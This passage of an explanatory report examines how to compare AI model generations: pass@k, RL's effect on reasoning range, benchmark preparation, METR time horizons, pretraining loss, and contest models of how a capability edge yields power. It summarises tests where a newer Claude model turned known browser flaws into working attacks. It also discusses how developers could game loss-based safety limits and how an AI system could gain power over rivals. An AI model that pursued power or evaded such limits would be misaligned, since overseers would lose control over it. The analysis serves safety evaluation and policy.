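The older model often could, if it already succeeds occasionally and there is a way to recognise a right answer. In those cases, the newer model does what the older one already could, but more reliably and with less help. On other tasks, the older model succeeds so rarely that nobody knows whether extra help would let it match the newer one.

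This question matters most on the fourth reading of "can do", where a model's ability is measured by the best result that any permitted method produces. As testers permit more attempts, training and tools, fewer tasks remain that only the newer model can do.

### Many attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

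pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. An older model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At lower values of p, the number of attempts soon becomes impractical:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
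| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under plain random sampling, p is never zero, because a language model gives every possible token some probability. Even random typing would produce a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts. How many attempts the older model needs is therefore a more useful question than whether it could ever succeed.

A test may not be able to show whether the older model could succeed with more attempts. If it fails 250 times out of 250, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would give it a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, or the rate could be one in a million.

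A benchmark average is not enough to calculate pass@k. A model with a 2% chance of solving each item will solve about 87% of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. A model that always solves 2% of the items and never solves the rest has the same average, but it will still solve only 2% with more attempts.

### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, even if the user can't tell which one. This measure is realistic for code that can be checked with tests. Without a checker, if a model is right 2% of the time, a user who picks one of its 100 answers at random has only a 2% chance of picking a right one. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If it gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote over 100 attempts will almost certainly choose that wrong answer.

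An imperfect checker also sets a limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

which is 29% for an older model with p = 0.02 and 97% for a newer one with p = 0.6. Further attempts produce more accepted answers but don't raise either share.

Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A high pass@k on such a test is good evidence of ability only if someone also checks the reasoning.

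### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much recent progress comes from post-training, so it matters whether post-training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers disagree about this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained successor when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt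 success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

For example, suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on five of them but lowers it to zero on the other five. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 5% to 45%, but with 14 or more attempts per problem, the original model solves more problems on average. The trained model also does not dominate the original, though few testers would notice, because detecting a fall from 5% to zero on one problem takes nearly 120 attempts per model by the sample-size formula given earlier.

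To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. They also concluded that the trained models' solutions were already within the original models' range. Part of the evidence for this was a measurement of how likely the original model was to write the trained model's answers, which covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions, solved more problems than its original at every number of attempts.

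Other researchers have replied that longer training does extend the range, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which long, carefully controlled training had this effect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also lists a study in which trained models produced solutions that the original model lacked.

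Cai and colleagues explain why ordinary training struggles with the hardest problems. A common algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i the weight

(reward of i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

Training then makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so the weights are too, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 0.1% and eight attempts, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. Longer training gives the model more chances of a rare first success, which may be why it sometimes works.

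Their remedy is to find the problems that a model can't solve in 256 attempts, or can barely solve, and show the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds with five models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Since a teacher supplied some of the solutions, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

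Most of the other work from 2026 supports a middle position. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but sustained training still modestly improved reasoning as well as formatting. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines why trained models can solve fewer problems than the originals when both get many attempts. It traces the losses to problems that the original model solved unreliably. Training commits the model to one way of answering these problems, and the model can lose the approach that sometimes worked.

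*Select and Improve* (2026) used artificial problems that a model could solve by working forwards or backwards. During reinforcement learning, models that had seen only one strategy extended it to longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 50 or 60%. A model that had seen both did better because it learned when to use each. None of the models invented a strategy. But dominance depends on the tasks a model can solve, not the strategies it uses, so solving a longer problem with an old strategy is a gain.

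Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of such a gain a user could get from the original model. They used 120 AIME problems and a model of 4 billion weights, whose single-attempt success rate had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. Forcing the original model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained one always did, raised its success rate to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Letting the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the text, recovered 90% of the gain. Only the first method is available to a user who doesn't have the trained model.

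The same experiment shows that giving both models the same number of attempts is not always a fair comparison. The trained model's answers averaged about 6,500 tokens and the original's about 3,250. With 16 attempts each, the trained model solved 40% of the problems and the original 30%, but the trained model used about twice as many tokens.

These studies cover open models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly test mathematics. Repeating them for GPT releases would require access to the models as they were before post-training, so it remains uncertain how much of the progress since GPT-5 consists of abilities that older models lacked.

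### Equal preparation for the test

A newer model may also lead because its training prepared it better for the kind of test in use. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training text. This differs from cheating, in which the training text includes the actual test questions.

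They tested 56 open models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To each benchmark they fitted the formula

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where C is the computation used in the first stage of training, c is the point at which scores rise above chance, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

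Next, they trained every model on the same task-specific examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Giving the extra training only to older models created a gap much like the original one.

On two other benchmarks, the newer models had almost no lead when scoring was based on the probability each model assigned to the possible answers. They led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

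The comparison is at equal computation, so it doesn't imply that an old, small model can match a new one that used far more. It is also unclear whether the extra training taught the ability or revealed one the model already had. A few thousand examples of a format can hardly teach general knowledge, but 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach mathematics. If so, the older models lacked the ability but could acquire it with little extra training.

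A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), applied the same idea to model rankings by fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Before this training, two benchmarks ranked a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. Afterwards, this rose to about 88% (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and after training a single component explained 86% of the variance in scores.

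When models are prepared equally, one that leads on one benchmark is more likely to lead on the others, which brings rankings closer to dominance. However, the sample ranges from GPT-2 to models with 14 billion weights, and a range that wide strengthens the correlations by itself. Even so, about one pair of models in eight changed order from one benchmark to another.

Researchers have extended this work to models trained for reasoning, but not to frontier models. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave each model one worked problem with its answer, then trained it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding responses that matched the model's own most common answer. Before this training, specially trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the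 lead almost disappeared, although models distilled from a stronger teacher kept an advantage. Because the method supplies only one correct answer, it provides better evidence than the earlier study did that the original model already had most of the ability.

The newest models in the ranking study date from 2024, and Wang and Heckel's main experiments used models from the same generation. These studies didn't compare newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, after giving them the same extra training. That comparison would require the models' weights or the developer's help.

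### When the older model almost never succeeds

The results of two Claude models on security tasks in 2026 are harder to explain if newer models only make old abilities more reliable. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Each model made five attempts at each of 50 flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of its 250 attempts (72%) and Opus 4.6 in two (0.8%).

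If Opus 4.6 had the same 0.8% chance on every flaw, it would need about 160 attempts to match Mythos Preview's single-attempt rate. But this estimate is based on only two successes, so the number of attempts needed could be anywhere from about 45 to 1,300. Both successes may also have come from unusually easy flaws, and then extra attempts would help little with the others. Running Opus 4.6 more times on each flaw would settle this, and a program can check automatically whether each attack works.

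In a second test, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, full control of the program, ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. If the models were equally good, Mythos Preview would get all ten successes only about once in 1,000 times. With no successes in about 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 could still have a success rate of up to 0.04%.

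Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, and attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company also designed and ran the tests itself. The Firefox test started from known crashes and left out some of the browser's defences, so the model's 72% success rate doesn't mean it could break into an ordinary user's browser that often.

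Stanislav Fort, of the security company AISLE, soon argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small or cheap models. All eight identified one of the main flaws, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. Results on a subtler flaw varied widely, though one small model explained it fully. Fort acknowledges this doesn't show that such models could find the flaws in a large project and build attacks by themselves.

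A further check two days after Anthropic's announcement weakened the result. Six of the models each examined the flawed code and the repaired code three times. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that called everything flawed would have passed the first test. The all-primes test of GPT-4 in 2023 had the same weakness. At that rate of false alarms, a scan of 10,000 sound functions (small units of code) would produce more than 6,000 false reports. Fort takes this as further evidence that the surrounding system, which has to filter out such reports, is essential.

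In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep tested how much isolating the code had helped. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight attempts at each of two of the flaws. Opus 4.6 missed the subtler flaw every time when shown the whole file that contained it. When shown only the right function, it identified two of the flaw's three parts in seven attempts and all three in the other. Much of its success therefore depended on being given the right function.

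These replies don't compare the older models with Mythos Preview on equal terms either. Anthropic found the subtler flaw in a search of about 1,000 runs across different files, which cost almost $20,000. Mythos Preview's success therefore also depended on many attempts and good checking, and its chance of finding that flaw in one run is unknown. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent, and identifies validation and setting priorities as the hard part.

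The tests support AISLE's point about recognising a flaw once someone has narrowed the search. They provide little evidence for or against Anthropic's larger claim about building working attacks, because Fort only asked the models questions and didn't require them to build one.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Two models can have an equal number of attempts and very unequal budgets. If attempts are independent and a checker catches every error, the expected cost of one success is

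(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with an older model and $10 with a newer one, and the success rates are those of the Firefox test. If checking is free, each success costs $12.50 with the older model and about $14 with the newer one. If an expert must spend $50 on checking each attempt, each success costs about $6,300 with the older model and $83 with the newer one. A cheap model that rarely succeeds can therefore compete on cost when checking is automatic, but hardly ever when people have to do it.

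Tools and grading also need to match. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups at finding one class of flaw, and an earlier Claude model found 69% more of these flaws than Mythos did. Mythos may really be worse at this task, but Semgrep graded it by a different method from the others and ran it in a product configured to look for many kinds of flaw at once. Running both Claude models in the same software, with the same instructions and grader, would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

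Human help is easy to overlook. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. If a specialist points the older model to the right function while the newer one searches alone, the older model's result partly reflects the specialist's work. The comparison should then count the specialist's hours among the older model's resources, or give the newer model the same hint.

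Relying on extra attempts also requires that failures do no harm. A company can run a coding model 160 times and keep the one program that passes its tests, but it can't take back a wrong reply once a customer has read it. On tasks that allow only one attempt, the older model can't match a newer model's higher success rate by trying again.

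## How large are the steps between generations, and are they growing?

By most measures, the steps are growing. The rate of progress has roughly doubled on two widely used scales, the ECI and the length of task a model can complete. In 2026, OpenAI's models began to improve about seven times faster than before at predicting text. But none of these scales has a unit that always stands for the same amount of ability, so we can't use them to tell whether the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 was larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

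### Why "how much better" is harder than "which is better"

A test can show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) contrasts test scores with temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense to ask whether a place is warming faster than it used to. But if one student gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, nobody concludes that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

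Percentage points are especially hard to interpret near the top of a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 leaves room for a gain of only 2.4 points, however much better its successor is. A statistician can stretch the top of the scale to correct for this, as the ECI's formula does, but the amount of stretching is a choice. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 99%:

| Scale | First step (50% to 88%) | Second step (88% to 99%) |
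|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 38 | 11 |
| Logistic curve (used by the ECI) | 1.99 | 2.60 |
| Normal curve | 1.17 | 1.15 |

Progress slows on the first scale, speeds up on the second and continues at about the same rate on the third. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark results as well as the logistic curve does.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem for the ECI's overall trend and the choice of benchmarks a larger one. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models could keep gaining points at the same rate while their real progress slowed. The ECI's formula can correct for this only by assuming that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark.

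Elo ratings have a clearer meaning because a difference in rating corresponds to a probability of winning. But that probability depends on the contest. The better player wins less reliably at backgammon than at chess because luck matters more. A model that wins 99.9% of comparisons has odds of about 1,000 to 1, which doesn't mean its work is 1,000 times better.

Lewis concludes that general capability may have no natural unit. A scale can still be useful if it predicts something people care about. Lewis acknowledges that IQ points, which also rest on convention, predict school and job performance fairly well. The measures below should therefore be judged by what they predict.

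### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have each model attempt the same tasks. For each model, they then fit a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need for a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. If β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one fifth that long.

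When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The horizon would grow a little over threefold in a year at the old rate and tenfold at the new one.

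A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails some tasks that take people less time. If β is 0.6, it fails one in five tasks that take people about five and a half hours, and an older model with a shorter horizon may succeed at some of those.

Extrapolating the trend has predicted later results fairly well. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The horizon reported in November was 27 hours, not far above the forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

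It is less clear how well the horizon predicts performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The growth rate would still apply to real work if the gap stayed constant, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

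### Why newer models are harder to measure

To measure a long horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail some of them, and such tasks are expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. In the version METR published in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the times for the other 26.

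Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the current doubling time. Time horizons are therefore too imprecise to show the size of a single step between releases two or three months apart. They are more useful for ranking models, because all the models attempt the same tasks and an error in a task's human time affects them all.

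The same reasoning explains why the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, then

log₂(c × h_new) − log₂(c × h_old) = log₂(h_new) − log₂(h_old)

and the number of doublings between two models doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern in METR's data. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that grew with task length could still distort the doubling time. This might happen if METR had recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

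Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, the trend overstates how much models improved while their time horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, and the recent doublings represent more progress than the doublings in that range.

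Finally, the 27-hour figure doesn't cover tasks that require judgement, which a program can't grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Pretraining loss

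The training task itself provides another measure, which doesn't require timing anybody. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. Over a text of N tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × [ log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N) ]

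where each probability depends on the tokens before it. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e^loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures, measured on company code that it had kept out of training. The figures in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with each converted to the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

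| | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The improvement from GPT-4 to the mathematics model looks small or large depending on the measure. It is a change from 40% to 47%, but over a passage of 100 tokens, the 0.15 drop in loss per token makes the correct text e^15, or about 3 million, times as probable. Neither number measures how much more useful the model is.

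In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

That ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate is so low. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The loss dropped early and then changed little for a long period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern in OpenAI's chart, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The recent rate is easier to interpret on its own, as about two steps a year of the size of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

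Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became far better at mathematics and programming. Almost all of those gains came from post-training, which loss doesn't capture because it describes the model before that stage.

Part of the flat period may be an artefact. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. Suppose a text has 250 tokens under the old method and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. If the new method splits the same text into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token and looks worse. Such a shift would hide some progress around 2024 and inflate the sevenfold ratio, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the method had changed again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes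 about AI risk, suspects that the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Training data can distort the measure too. A model that has seen more code like OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) used benchmarks instead of loss in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which compared small models trained on data from different years. They found that better data contributed more than three times as much as better model designs to gains in training efficiency from 2019 to 2025.

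Explanations for the fall in loss in 2026 also differ. AI may have begun to speed up pretraining research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas it should keep falling as fast or faster if AI is driving the improvement.

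### Has progress sped up?

The measures agree on the direction but not on the amount or the date:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | doubles every 7 months (2019 to 2025) | doubles every 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.9 |
| Best ECI score | before April 2024 | after April 2024 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falls 0.022 a year (2022 to early 2026) | falls 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 7.1 |

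The ECI figure comes from Epoch AI, which connects the change with the arrival of reasoning models.

The ECI shows no obvious jump in 2026. Epoch AI rates GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at 158.6, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. OpenAI's best models therefore gained about 15 points a year both before and after March. But the uncertainty interval for GPT-5.4 Pro starts at 156.1. If its true rating were that low, the pace would have risen from about 11 points a year before March to 20 after. The data are too imprecise to rule out a substantial acceleration.

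A steady rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in time horizons can describe the same progress. If the ECI rises 15 points a year and time horizons double every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. Lewis points out how much the choice of scale affects the apparent size of a step. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (about 5 to 12 hours) would be larger than all the progress before it.

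Anthropic's internal data, which METR had access to, also suggests a speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, on an internal version of the ECI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to help from AI, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026).

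*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, questions whether AI is now driving the pace of progress. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and the slope of Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same effect of reinforcement learning arriving later. A second acceleration at either company would be better evidence that AI is driving the pace.

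The speed-up may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, though it had too little early data to be sure. If steps are growing in some skills and not in others, the mix of strengths will change more from one model to the next, and a larger average step won't make it much more likely that a new model can do everything its predecessor could.

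### How far behind are the followers?

A lag in time avoids the problem of units. It is

lag = (date when the follower reached a score) − (date when the leader reached it)

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the release dates, so percentages, logistic units and hours all give the same lag if they rank the models in the same order. In Epoch AI's table, for example, Google first passed GPT-5's rating with Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro, although that model's interval overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's.

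Most published lags compare open-weight models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Open-weight models may be further behind in cybersecurity than in general, but the two estimates used different tests and dates, and new models came out in between.

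These lags cover only public models. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the published lag is three months and the leader's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, a follower with no unreleased model is seven months behind. Followers may have unreleased models too, so the published lag can be too low or too high. It is more likely to be too low when the leader holds models back for long periods, for instance for safety testing.

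The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. A follower three months behind the leader has a horizon about 26% shorter if horizons double every seven months, and 44% shorter if they double every 3.6 months.

### Turning a measure into a limit

OpenAI wants to use one of these measures to slow development when necessary. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise as safeguards improved. They suggested perplexity as the measure.

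Loss has three advantages as the basis for a limit. A developer knows it before post-training begins, so a limit could take effect before the model has acquired most of its practical skills. Unlike many benchmarks, it has no ceiling that models are about to reach. A limit on loss would also work better than a limit on computing power, because loss also reflects gains from more efficient training, as a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz points out.

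Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's history supports the objection about missing capabilities. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress up to GPT-5.2. Developers would also have had a reason to move effort into post-training, where the limit didn't apply.

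A developer could also easily game a limit by leaving code out of pretraining and teaching it later, which would make its loss look high. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because companies use different data and split text differently, and OpenAI's test set is private. Mowshowitz argues that developers can start by tracking changes within their own model families, which would reveal sudden jumps but couldn't support a single limit for everyone.

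It is also unclear where to set the limit. No loss value corresponds to human ability, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI learned only afterwards that major mathematical results began at a loss of about 0.76. A stronger rule would combine loss with tests of finished models, such as time horizons and hacking tests, and apply once a model crossed any of the limits. A developer that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would then meet one of the other limits.

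Any such rule would have to work quickly. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five to six months. At the rate before 2026, the same drop would have taken about three years.

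## Why does a capability gap matter for the power a system can gain?

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, even when others try to prevent them. An AI system could have power of its own, or it could add to the power of the people who control it. Either the system or those people could have power without choosing to use it.

### Absolute and relative capability

Some outcomes depend on absolute capability, which is whether a system can do a task at all. Proving a theorem is an example, because nobody is working to stop the proof. Other outcomes, such as winning a lawsuit or breaking into a guarded network, require beating an opponent, so they depend on relative capability, which is how well a system does a task compared with its rivals and anyone defending against it.

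A new release can raise absolute capability without changing relative capability. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit switch to a newer model that writes better legal arguments. The arguments improve, but neither side becomes more likely to win. If only one side switches, its chances of winning go up.

A developer's relative capability depends partly on which models it keeps to itself. An unreleased model, such as the one in OpenAI's loss chart that is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, gives its developer an advantage over everyone else, whereas customers who can all buy the same model gain no advantage over one another.

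### When does a small edge decide a contest?

Economists often describe contests with a formula named after Gordon Tullock. If the two sides have strengths a and b, then

chance that the first side wins = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

The exponent r sets how much strength counts compared with luck. At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and as r grows the stronger side wins more and more reliably. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning:

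| | 5% stronger | 20% stronger | Twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 51% | 55% | 67% |
| r = 3 | 54% | 63% | 89% |
| r = 10 | 62% | 86% | 99.9% |

Competition for ordinary customers probably has a low r. A slightly better chatbot doesn't win every user, because people want different things from chatbots and many never compare them. Races for a single prize have a high r, as in some financial markets, where the trader whose order arrives a microsecond earlier gets the whole trade.

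Repetition also makes a small edge matter more. If whoever wins most of 101 rounds takes everything, a side with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of taking everything. A system that made thousands of deals could gain a lot from an edge too small to notice in any one of them, which is one reason to study how models bargain with each other.

The formula does not determine r for a real contest. Capability has no natural unit, and squaring everyone's strength while halving r gives exactly the same chances. Estimating r requires observing how often the stronger side wins, which nobody can do in advance for a contest that happens only once.

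The formula also treats the two sides alike, whereas attackers and defenders often have different tasks. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The defender finds and repairs each with a probability of 95%, and the attacker finds each with a probability of 5%. If all these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)^100 = 22%

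The defender is 19 times as likely as the attacker to find any given flaw, but still loses more than a fifth of the time because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed.

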